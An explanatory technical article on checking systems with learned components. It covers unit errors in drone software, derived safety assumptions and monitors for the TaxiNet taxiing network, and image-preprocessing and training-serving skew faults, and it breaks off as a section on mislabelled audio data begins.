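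Mistakes of scale also happen in current software. Taylor and colleagues describe one in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source control program for drones. To estimate how far the drone will be from an obstacle after some time, the code subtracts the distance travelled, in metres, from the present gap, in centimetres, and divides the result by 100. If the gap is 10 metres (1,000 centimetres) and the drone approaches at 2 metres per second for 4 seconds, the remaining gap should be 2 metres, but the code computes (1,000 − 8) / 100 = 9.92. A checker that tracks only dimensions accepts the subtraction because both quantities are lengths.

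### Where the checker gets the units

The checker must be given the units of at least some variables. One approach is to build units into the programming language's types, as F# does, using an idea that Ore and colleagues credit to Kennedy. A value in newton-seconds and a value in pound-seconds then have different types, and the compiler rejects code that uses one where the other is required. The compiler can also infer units that the programmer doesn't specify. For example, it can infer that a function that squares its input turns any unit u into u².

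F# discards units after checking them, so they add no overhead when the program runs. But a file written by such a program contains bare numbers, and the program that reads it has to rely on whatever units the programmer declared. The orbiter's error crossed this kind of boundary, between software from two organisations.

Alternatively, each value can carry its unit while the program runs. The software then converts units before adding, so 2 pound-seconds plus 3 newton-seconds gives 11.9 newton-seconds. It can also write the unit beside the number in the file. Tracking units this way takes extra computing time, and the label has to be correct. If SM_FORCES had written "newton-seconds" on every line because the format called for it, the navigation software would have accepted the same wrong numbers.

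Both methods require programmers to annotate their code, and few do. Ore and colleagues found that only three of 213 robot software projects used boost::units, a C++ library that adds unit types. None used a language with built-in unit support, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had selected projects written in C++.

They therefore tried to infer units from unannotated code. Their projects all used the Robot Operating System, a popular collection of shared libraries in which, for example, a particular field always holds a velocity in metres per second. The researchers spent three to four days recording the units of 246 such fields and functions, and their tool propagated these units through each program by the rules above. When a program adds a value with a known unit to one with an unknown unit, the tool treats the units as the same. When the program multiplies them, the tool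 treats the result's unit as partly unknown and assigns lower confidence to any inconsistency that follows.

The tool analysed 934,124 lines of code in 108 minutes and found inconsistencies in 11% of the projects. The researchers then judged each report by hand:

| Confidence of the report | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| Low | 64 | 107 | 37% |

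A real inconsistency isn't always a bug. Of the 40 high-confidence cases, 33 were variables that held different units at different times, which may be harmless reuse of a temporary variable. Only seven involved adding or comparing quantities with different units. In one program that added metres to square metres, the developers acknowledged the fault and fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it. Ore and colleagues also showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers, who called the inconsistency problematic in 45 of their 80 answers, said "maybe" in 27 and said no in 8. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies the tool missed. When the same tool later checked 3,484 repositories, reporting only high-confidence findings, it flagged 211 of the repositories, or 6%.

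The shared libraries cover only part of a program. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) noted that outside the library types, the tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the variables that hold physical quantities. Their own tool, Phys, also uses variable names as clues. For example, a name ending in "position" suggests metres. Names are less reliable clues in drone software, where a variable called "altitude" may hold metres in one place and centimetres in another.

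Taylor and colleagues instead ran the drone software in a simulator and compared its variables with quantities whose units they knew. A variable that always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres is probably an altitude in metres, and one that is always 100 times as large is probably in centimetres. If the drone's altitude eventually reaches the value of a command variable such as target_altitude, the two probably have the same unit. They combined these guesses with the declared units of the messages that drones exchange with ground stations. Units are easy to confuse in that message format because more than 450 fields use metres and 35 use centimetres.

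The tool found 14 previously unknown errors in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone control program. Only two were errors of scale, such as a GPS driver that failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most of the 14 (12 in the paper's table, 13 in its text) involved the frame of reference, meaning the point and direction from which a program measures. For example, ArduPilot accepted obstacle angles measured from any starting direction and treated them all as measured from the front of the drone. Units cannot express a frame of reference, so the tool tracks frames separately. In five randomly chosen files, 12 of its 32 reports were false alarms. Causes included incorrectly inferred units and a failure to recognise a function that converts units.

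Ore and colleagues' inference tool would have missed the orbiter's error because the dimensions agree. SA4U can represent the difference in units, but it would have needed evidence that the thruster figures inside SM_FORCES were in pounds. If they were plain numbers in the code, someone would still have had to look up their source or run the program on a firing of known strength.

### Why networks are harder to check

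A neural network takes in an array of numbers without units. One row might hold a patient's age in years, body mass in kilograms and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, so each column needs its own unit label. The network multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results. A unit checker would reject this sum unless each weight carried the inverse unit of its column, but training produces weights without units.

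Engineers also usually rescale the inputs first, by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. Kilograms divided by kilograms have no unit, so dimensional analysis has nothing to compare after this step. Engineers therefore have to check the unit before rescaling, when the raw data, the average and the standard deviation all have units.

Suppose a network was trained on patients with an average weight of 80 kilograms and a standard deviation of 20. A new patient weighs 80 kilograms, but the record gives the weight in pounds, as 176. The rescaled input should be 0 but becomes (176 − 80) / 20 = 4.8. The 176 passes a range check that allows 30 to 250 kilograms. The training data included few if any patients this heavy, but the network still returns a risk score in the usual format. In the program that estimates a drone's distance from an obstacle, an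 engineer can at least read the line that subtracts metres from centimetres. The network's code has no such line, because it is the same whichever unit the data are in.

Comparing a value with other data can still reveal a wrong unit. If the record also gives a height of 1.75 metres, a weight of 176 kilograms implies a body mass index of 57, which is rare enough to justify checking the record. If every hospital switched to pounds at once, the average input would jump from 80 to 176, and a monitor would easily detect the change. But if only one clinic that supplies 3% of the records uses pounds, and its patients are otherwise typical, the average rises only to about 83. Grouping the records by clinic makes the fault much easier to see, because that clinic's average is 2.2 times that of the others, which matches the number of pounds in a kilogram.

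## TaxiNet: deriving what a runway-following network must get right

The conditions that failed on Ariane 5 and the Mars Climate Orbiter were simple to state, such as that a number stays below a limit or that a file is in newton-seconds. Nobody can write such a condition for a network that steers by camera, because nobody knows how to describe the images on which it works correctly. Researchers at NASA, Boeing and several universities therefore modelled the parts of a taxiing system that they understood, and computed the conditions the network's output must meet for the aircraft to stay safe.

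### The taxiing system and its two limits

Boeing's experimental system guides an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, the paved route between a runway and the terminal. From a 360 by 200 pixel colour image taken by a camera on the aircraft, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons.

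Boeing required the aircraft to always stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would take it off the taxiway, and to never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because a larger angle would make it hard to bring back.

A direct proof would have to cover every image the camera might take, and each image contains 216,000 numbers. Verification tools give partial results for smaller networks, but according to Păsăreanu and colleagues, nobody knows how to turn those results into a guarantee about the aircraft. A flight simulator can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none.

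They therefore split the system as in the braking example, with the controller and the aircraft's movement in one part and the camera and the network in the other. They analysed only the first part, and allowed the estimates it receives to be wrong in any way. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is perfect, so any danger comes from wrong estimates.

### The model of the controller and the aircraft

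The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into three bands: the centre, within 2.7 metres of the line, and a band on either side out to 8 metres. It also divides the heading into three classes: straight, within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and left or right of that, out to 35 degrees. The network can therefore give nine different estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

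| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left band | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre band | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right band | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The model of the aircraft is equally simple. If the aircraft turns right while pointing straight ahead, it moves one band to the right and then points right. If it goes straight while pointing right, it moves another band to the right. If it turns left while pointing right, it stays in the same band and points straight ahead again. If it turns right while pointing right, its heading goes past 35 degrees, and if it moves right from the right band, it leaves the taxiway.

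### Computing the weakest assumption

Many assumptions about the network would keep the aircraft safe. "Every estimate is correct" is one, but it asks for far too much. If M is the controller with the aircraft and P is the safety property, the weakest assumption A is the one for which, for every possible component N that supplies the estimates,

M ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

Any network that meets A keeps the aircraft safe, and any network that keeps the aircraft safe meets A.

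The algorithm works on labelled transition systems, which are diagrams of states joined by labelled arrows. Here each label is a true position, an estimate or a command. Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted an algorithm from 2002 that has five steps:

1. Compose the model with an error automaton, a small machine that moves to an error state as soon as the aircraft breaks one of the limits. Then hide every label that is not part of the interface, such as the commands.
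2. Propagate the error backwards. An aircraft in the right band that points right and has just received the command to go straight will leave the taxiway whatever the network does next, so this state also counts as an error. The propagation passes through hidden steps and through updates of the true position, because the network cannot prevent either. It stops at an estimate, because the network could have given a different one.
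3. Determinise. With some labels hidden, one visible sequence may lead to several states. The algorithm merges these into a single state, and counts the merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. Complete the diagram. The algorithm sends every sequence that the system never produces to an extra state with no restrictions, because there is no reason to forbid it.
5. Remove the error state and every arrow that leads to it. The remaining diagram contains exactly the permitted sequences.

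The third step makes the result cautious by rejecting every sequence of estimates that might lead to an accident, not only those that certainly will.

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with narrower position bands, on a laptop and with only the estimates as labels:

| Position bands | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
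| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption stays small enough for an engineer to read or a monitor to check quickly, but the computing time grew 28-fold when the number of bands roughly doubled from 51 to 101. The analysis still used only three classes of heading and did not account for speed. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can run into state explosion, and suggest grouping outputs that lead the controller to the same decision.

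### Which wrong estimates are harmless

When the labels include the true positions, a second algorithm can break the assumption down into local specifications. Each of these states which estimates are acceptable for one true position. For an aircraft in the right band that points right, the specification is

(true position right and true heading right) ⇒ the estimate is (centre, right), (right, straight) or (right, right).

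This aircraft has to turn left, because either of the other commands would break a limit. According to the table of commands, the controller turns left for exactly these three estimates, so the two that are wrong are harmless.

Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres to the right of the line and points 20 degrees to the right. If TaxiNet outputs 0 metres and 20 degrees, it is wrong by 6 metres, but the aircraft still turns left. If it outputs 2.6 metres and 11 degrees, it is wrong by only 3.4 metres and 9 degrees, but the controller classifies the aircraft as central and straight, steers it straight ahead, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Developers usually report a network's average error, which does not distinguish between these two cases.

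More estimates are acceptable in other positions. An aircraft in the right band that points straight ahead can go straight or turn left, so six of the nine estimates are acceptable. For an aircraft in the centre that points straight ahead, all nine are acceptable because it can recover from one wrong turn.

These specifications can considerably change how a network is judged. Păsăreanu and colleagues published the probability of each estimate, measured on Boeing's images. For an aircraft in the right-hand band and pointing right, TaxiNet gets both classes correct only about 31% of the time (0.602 × 0.516), if we treat errors in position and heading as independent. It gives one of the three acceptable estimates about 74% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the specifications in testing and training, so that developers penalise only the errors that matter. They had not yet tried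 this in training, but report that their industrial partner was using the specifications to help draw up requirements for the network.

Meeting every local specification is sufficient for safety. The local specifications are slightly stricter than the weakest assumption because they apply to each image regardless of what came before, but this lets developers check them on single labelled photographs instead of whole sequences.

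### A monitor that sees only estimates

In operation, a monitor could check each estimate against the assumption and stop the aircraft before a forbidden estimate reaches the controller. The monitor has to use a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, because the full version refers to the true position, which the aircraft doesn't know.

In general, this version has to be stricter. Suppose an aircraft points straight ahead but may have started in either the left band or the right one. If the monitor could observe that the aircraft was in the right band, it could accept any estimate that leads to "turn left". Without that information, it must reject all of those estimates, because turning left would take an aircraft in the left band off the taxiway. It must also reject estimates that lead to "turn right", since the aircraft may be in the right band. It can therefore accept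 only the three estimates that lead to "go straight", and would reject even a correct estimate that leads to a turn. In worse cases, no sequence of estimates is acceptable and the assumption is empty.

The TaxiNet model avoids this loss because the modelled aircraft always starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and each command has exactly one effect. The monitor can therefore work out the true position from the estimates so far. The seven states of the assumption match the seven combinations of band and heading that the aircraft can safely reach (it cannot be in the left band and point right, or the reverse). With 101 bands, the same count gives 3 × 101 − 2 = 301 combinations. If a gust or a slippery surface moves a real aircraft in a way that the model does not include, the monitor is wrong about the position, and its guarantee no longer applies.

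A forbidden estimate makes the monitor abort, and over a long enough run one is almost certain to occur. If each estimate independently has a probability p of being forbidden, the probability of at least one in n estimates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, this probability is 63% after 100 estimates and 99.3% after 500. For a network ten times as good, with p = 0.001, it reaches 99.3% after 5,000. Real estimates are not independent and p depends on the position, so this formula is only an illustration. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability properly for two versions of TaxiNet with different accuracies. It tended towards 1 for both, but much more slowly for the more accurate version.

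According to the published probabilities, an aircraft in the centre that points straight ahead has a 29% chance of getting an estimate that makes it turn right, mostly because TaxiNet often mistakes "straight" for "left". The next estimate must then make it turn left, and there is a 26% chance that it does not, so the chance of an abort in this way alone is about 7.6% within two estimates. The real danger is lower than in the model, where one wrong command moves the aircraft into another band, but a monitor that stops the aircraft this often would be of little practical use.

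### Replacing the camera and the network with probabilities

The weakest assumption shows which networks would be safe, but not how dangerous a particular network is without a monitor. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, estimated this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, which lists how often the network gave each estimate for each true value. For the heading, the counts were:

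| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

The network does much better when the aircraft points left than when it points right, which Păsăreanu and colleagues tentatively attribute to the camera's position. They also say that TaxiNet does not make blatant errors such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the line. The counts for position mostly support this, but for heading, the network output left when the aircraft pointed right in 211 of 1,972 images, or 11%.

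Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. For example, an aircraft that points straight ahead gets the estimate "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The whole system then becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true position, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model depends on the number of possible estimates and not on the size of the network.

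The study also tested a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses the estimate. The researchers searched the network's dense layers for patterns of neuron values that tend to accompany a position error above 1 metre or a heading error above 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards it and takes another picture, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. The results were:

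| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position band (of five) | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading class (of three) | 69.99% | 76% |

The guard is useful but crude. It rejected 1,983 images, of which TaxiNet had the heading class wrong in 1,143 and right in 840. It passed another 2,190 images with a wrong heading class. In the Markov chain, the guard lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway, and the system very rarely aborted. But the chain gives each new image an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%. If the cause is glare or a dirty lens, the next image will probably be rejected as well.

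The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the results. This was so much slower that they could not go beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never placed an aircraft from the far left band to the right of the centre band, but only 398 images showed an aircraft in the far left band. If the true rate of this error were 0.7%, a sample of that size would still contain no examples of it about 6% of the time.

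### What survives a change in the light

The closed-loop analysis also explicitly assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the 11,108 images are a representative, independent sample from it. In contract terms, the guarantee is now required of the data rather than the network.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre band and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet reported the correct state in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for "left" in 44. In the dark images, it was correct in 499 and made this mistake in 621.

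They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and joined the chains into sequences of two stretches, each of 20 steps. The next table gives the highest probability of an error for an aircraft that starts, with a probability of at least 90%, in the centre band and pointing straight ahead:

| Light in the first and second stretch | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
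| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from the earlier method, which in effect samples the lighting again at every step. The figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and far too low for one in the dark. Collecting more images in the same proportions would not fix this, because the lighting does not switch between midday and night while an aircraft taxis.

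The derivation of the weakest assumption uses no images, so a change in lighting cannot invalidate it. A monitor based on this assumption would keep the modelled aircraft safe in the dark, though it would abort more often. The probabilities, and any statement about how often the monitor will intervene, no longer hold when the lighting changes.

Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for when the order of bright and dark stretches isn't known in advance. Suppose that, from any start in a certain set, the probability of an error in the next stretch is at most ε, and that aircraft that get through without an error end the stretch in the same set. Then, by induction over time, the probability of an error in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. For TaxiNet they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five stretches, too high to be useful. The bound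 is more useful for a system that makes no errors. They also modelled a small racing car that steers by laser measurements, and from suitable starts it never failed on straight pieces of track, so ε is 0 there and the bound is 0 for a track of any length.

Watson and colleagues warn against taking the error probabilities at face value, because the models are highly simplified. The difference between bright and dark conditions is more reliable than any single figure. The method also needs an expert to list the relevant conditions beforehand, and it assumes that conditions change suddenly, so it doesn't cover gradual changes such as dusk.

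### Bounding the error as a function of the state

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the approach of Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues (2022) the closest to their own. Later work in this line uses the name "perception contracts". Such a contract limits how far an estimate may be from the truth, and the limit can depend on the true state. For example, a larger error might be acceptable near the centre line than near the edge.

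A bound of this kind is easy to understand and test, but it can exclude harmless errors. In the earlier example, the aircraft that is 6 metres to the right and points 20 degrees to the right is safe if the heading error stays below 8 degrees and the position error below 8 metres. It is also safe if the position error stays below 3 metres and the heading error below 31 degrees. A contract with one limit for each quantity can use only one of these pairs of limits, whereas the weakest assumption allows both.

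Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues use training data to find a suitable bound, then measure how closely the real network keeps to it. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that this gives only an empirical, probabilistic result, whereas their assumption needs no data and gives a strict guarantee. But that guarantee holds only if the network satisfies the assumption, and the monitor's growing chance of an abort shows that TaxiNet does not. Both approaches therefore need an empirical measurement of the network. Watson and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both, which is that such a contract gives no measure of how safe the system is when the network violates it.

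Zheng and colleagues mention newer work that derives state-dependent bounds by conformal prediction. This statistical method uses the errors on a set of labelled examples to choose a limit that a given share of future errors, such as 95%, will stay within. It also relies on future images resembling the examples.

### Combining proofs, specifications and tests

A large system may include parts that engineers can prove correct, parts with a manufacturer's specification and parts that they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines all three kinds of evidence. The tool gives each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds, and a confidence level for that bound. A proof gives a probability of 1, simulated tests give a statistical bound, and engineers can enter an outside guarantee, such as a manufacturer's specification, as an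 assumption. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least 0.99 and 0.96, the tool calculates that both hold with a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.95. It also records which evidence supports each conclusion.

One of their two examples is an automatic braking system, like the one in the first section but with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. The learned camera system has no guarantee. The braking system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 1 metre of the true distance, so is the median, because the camera's reading can be the median only if it lies between the other two. The conditions for both guarantees held in 35% of the simulated situations. A proof replaces testing for these, so the tool could use all its simulation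 time on the other 65%.

Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the whole system at once. The other example was a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, where the sensors' rated conditions covered 53% of the situations:

| | Bound after 8 hours, whole system tested | Bound after 8 hours, combined evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

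The combined method took 15 minutes on the braking system, and less than four hours on the drone, to exceed what eight hours of ordinary testing achieved. The braking system's proofs took a long time to write by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. A faulty proof would not have passed, because the proof assistant Lean checks every proof and ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts.

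These gains depend on several assumptions that the study did not test. Vin and colleagues took the manufacturers' guarantees as true and assumed that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The results apply to the simulated systems, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The examples do not include a real perception network either. In the braking example, the "camera" reading is the true distance plus a small random error, which leaves out the kind of failure that TaxiNet showed in the dark. The method makes good use of guarantees for the ordinary parts of a system, but it still has to test the learned part, and the reliability of those tests depends on the quality of the simulated images.

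### Stating the conditions

The TaxiNet studies are unusual in stating what they assume about the network and its data. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offer guarantees for systems with both software and physical parts. It defines an assumption as the condition that allows someone to move from a guarantee about a model to one about the real system. For TaxiNet, one such condition is that the real aircraft responds to commands as the modelled one does.

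Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by subject. Assumptions about the model made up 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when their systems contained one. The few that did mostly described properties fixed during training, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Most papers treated the network as one more mathematical function. Li and colleagues point out that when a guarantee in such a paper fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Perception assumptions also accompanied safety guarantees less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance, although a missed obstacle is an obvious threat to safety. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because the labels involve judgement and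 the survey left out papers without an obvious guarantee.

In its concept paper *First Usable Guidance for Level 1 Machine Learning Applications* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to put at least some of these conditions in writing by defining an operational design domain, the ranges of conditions in which the learned component should work. Zheng and colleagues include this domain among the assumptions in a perception component's contract. For TaxiNet, it might cover taxiway width, weather, aircraft speed and light level. If the domain included both day and night, the developer would have to show that the network works in the dark, a claim that Watson and colleagues' results contradict. A domain limited to bright light is a stronger assumption, but a light sensor can check it before the system takes control.

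## Image preprocessing: the same model with differently prepared inputs

TaxiNet made far more mistakes in the dark than in bright light. A network can lose just as much accuracy in perfect light if a program preprocesses its images differently than in training. Preprocessing covers every transformation that a program applies to raw data before a model receives them. For photographs, it consists of steps such as resizing and rescaling, which developers often implement once for training and again for the product.

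### Four faults on a phone

In *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured how much damage such differences do. They ran six well-known image classifiers on phones and introduced one preprocessing fault at a time. The apps read standard test photographs from storage instead of the camera, so every run used the same images.

An app that feeds camera pictures to a neural network extracts the red, green and blue values, shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts, and converts the values from whole numbers to decimals. The right way to do each step depends on the network. For example, MobileNet takes colours in the order red, green, blue, scaled from −1 to 1. VGG takes them in the order blue, green, red, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. Nothing in the array that reaches the network indicates which convention it follows.

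| Step | Example of the mismatch | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Interpolating between neighbouring pixels instead of averaging over areas | 1–3% |
| Channel order | Blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue | 7–19% |
| Normalisation | Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Orientation | Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Accuracy here is the share of pictures for which the network's first answer is right. The loss from rotation is surprising, because most of these networks' developers had included randomly rotated or flipped pictures in the training data. None of the four faults produces an error message, and the loss from resizing is easy to overlook. Converting a network to the format that phones use lowered accuracy by 1–2% on its own, so a developer who sees a drop of 2% has little reason to suspect the resizing code.

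Other tasks were less affected. For two networks that locate objects in a picture, the wrong channel order or scale lowered the usual score by up to 4%, and the wrong resizing method changed it by 0.1%. Wrongly scaled inputs made two speech recognisers significantly worse, but Qiu and colleagues saw much smaller effects in networks that outlined objects or judged the tone of a text. When they converted film reviews to lower case, the numbers inside the network changed drastically but its accuracy did not change. A check that reports every difference in the data will therefore raise some false alarms.

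### Why a range check accepts the wrong scale

A fault like this can go undetected in normalisation, for example. Let p be a raw pixel value from 0 to 255. The training program computes x = p / 127.5 − 1, but the app computes y = p / 255, so y = (x + 1) / 2.

| Raw pixel | Value in training | Value in the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1 | 0 |
| 64 | −0.498 | 0.251 |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 0.004 | 0.502 |
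| 255 (white) | 1 | 1 |

The app halves the image's contrast and brightens it. Black pixels get the value that mid-grey had in training, and mid-grey pixels get the value that a pixel of about 191 had. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a washed-out photograph, which the network still partly recognises.

Every value in the last column lies between −1 and 1, so a range check passes. The comparison of contracts from the first section also passes, because [0, 1] lies inside [−1, 1]. The declared assumption was too weak because the network needs −1 to mean black, which a range cannot express. The opposite mistake is easier to catch, because a network trained on values from 0 to 1 would receive a negative number from the first dark pixel.

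A check on the distribution of values does catch the fault. If the training pixels have an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the app's pixels have an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An even simpler test is to look for negative values, which the app's pixels never have. A correctly prepared picture of a snowfield may also have none, but if only 2% of correctly prepared pictures have none, the probability of ten unrelated ones in a row having none is about 10⁻¹⁷.

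The same kind of check works less well for the other faults. Reversing the channels doesn't change the average over all three colours, so a monitor has to track each colour separately. If red averages 124 in training and blue 104, the faulty app swaps the two averages. Individual pictures might vary by about 40, which hides a difference of 20, but the average of 100 pictures varies by only about 4. This check can't detect rotation, the most damaging of the four faults, because rotation moves the pixels without changing their values, so every average, spread and histogram stays the same. The phone's orientation sensor could reveal it, and ML-EXray can record the sensor's readings along with the image data.

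### Comparing the app with a reference pipeline

ML-EXray looks for faults by running the same images through the app and through a reference pipeline, a second program that prepares images as in training. The developer first adds a few lines of code to the app so that it logs its intermediate results. The tool compares the accuracy of the two pipelines. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares their outputs layer by layer, using the root-mean-square difference divided by the range of the layer's outputs. For example, if a layer's outputs run from −2 to 6 and the two pipelines typically differ by 0.4, the normalised difference is 0.4 / 8 = 5%.

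A large difference at the network's input points to preprocessing, and a sudden jump in the difference at a later layer points to the arithmetic in that layer. Finally, the tool runs assertions, which are short functions that each test for one mistake. The assertion for channel order swaps red and blue in the app's data and reports that the channels were reversed if the result matches the reference.

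This method also found two previously unknown bugs in TensorFlow Lite, a program for running networks on phones. Some 8-bit MobileNet models had 0% accuracy. The layer-by-layer comparison traced the problem to one type of convolution in MobileNet version 2, and to both that convolution and the averaging layers in version 3.

Checking the preprocessing this way took four lines of code, compared with 25 without the tool. Basic logging added at most 3 milliseconds per picture. Logging every layer took between 14 seconds and nearly two minutes and produced up to 478 megabytes of data, so it is better suited to debugging before release than to monitoring in use.

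The comparison depends on a correct reference. App developers often have to write their own, and if they don't know that the network needs values from −1 to 1, they may make the same mistake in both pipelines, and the comparison won't reveal it. Qiu and colleagues therefore supplied ready-made references for common models. They noted that some models, such as EfficientDet, have the preprocessing built into the model file. This is probably the better solution where available, because nobody has to rewrite the code.

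Qiu and colleagues chose their four faults after talking to engineers who ship such products. The exact losses were measured on networks of that period and are a poor guide to current ones, but the type of fault has persisted. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, distinguish missing preprocessing from incorrect preprocessing, such as inconsistent scaling to [0, 1] and [−1, 1]. Their experiments covered only missing steps, partly because they knew of no systematic way to simulate incorrect ones.

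### Schemas and training-serving skew

Many commercial models take tables as input instead of images. One program may build the training table overnight from stored records, while another builds the same columns in a fraction of a second when a customer places an order. If the two programs produce different data, engineers call the difference training-serving skew.

The first defence is a schema for the table. Suppose a shop has a model that predicts whether a customer will return an order. Its schema might declare:

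| Column | Type | Permitted values | May be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Text | phone, tablet, desktop | No |
| Order value in euros | Decimal | 0 to 10,000 | No |
| Days since last order | Whole number | 0 or more | Yes, for new customers |

A program can check every row against these rules and reject a negative order value or a device called "Phone" with a capital letter. But if the training program leaves the last column blank for new customers and the live program writes 0, the rows still pass because the schema permits 0, and the model treats every new customer as someone who already bought something that day.

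Engineers can find this fault by comparing individual rows. They record what the live program sent to the model for a few thousand orders, run the training program on the same orders, and look for cells that differ. This method is precise, but it requires the customer records as they stood at the time of each order.

They can also compare whole columns without matching the rows. Let pᵢ be the share of value i in the training data and qᵢ its share in the live data. A simple measure of skew is the largest difference between them,

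d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If phones, tablets and desktops make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the training data but 55%, 20% and 25% of the live data, d is 0.15. An engineer might set the alarm at 0.05.

A statistical test can do the same job, but it becomes too sensitive with many rows. The chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the values. For 100 live orders with the shares above, this gives 15²/70 + 0 + 15²/10 = 25.7, far above the 5.99 that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. But for a million orders, a fall in the desktop share from 10% to 9.9% and an equal rise in the phone share give 11.4, which also triggers the alarm even though the change hardly matters.

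Comparing rows can show whether a program is wrong or the customers have changed, which comparing columns cannot. If both programs give the same values for the same orders, the customers have changed, and the shop may need to retrain the model instead of fixing the code.

Few developers seem to use such checks, even where they are readily available. *MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches source code for misuses of the machine-learning services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These services can often detect schema mismatches. Amazon's, for example, raises an alert when the schemas of the training and evaluation data disagree. The tool scanned 817 systems and found no testing for schema mismatches in 96% of them and no monitoring for changes in the data in 97%. In a separate evaluation on 107 systems, an average of 96.7% of the misuses it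 reported were real. However, it examines only code and configuration files, so it would miss monitoring set up elsewhere. Public code also includes many demonstrations and exercises, so the rates for commercial products are probably lower.

### Wrong labels that passed validation

Some faults leave every column intact and break only the connection between columns. Ovaska, Kultanen and colleagues (2021) made two such mistakes in *Deep Neural Network Voice Activity Detector for Downsampled Audio Data*. They were training a network to detect when someone is speaking, using data from a badge worn around the neck. For privacy, the badge sends only the average volume, 20 times a second, instead of recording sound. To get labels, the researchers filmed a meeting of six people wearing badges and marked in the video when each person spoke.

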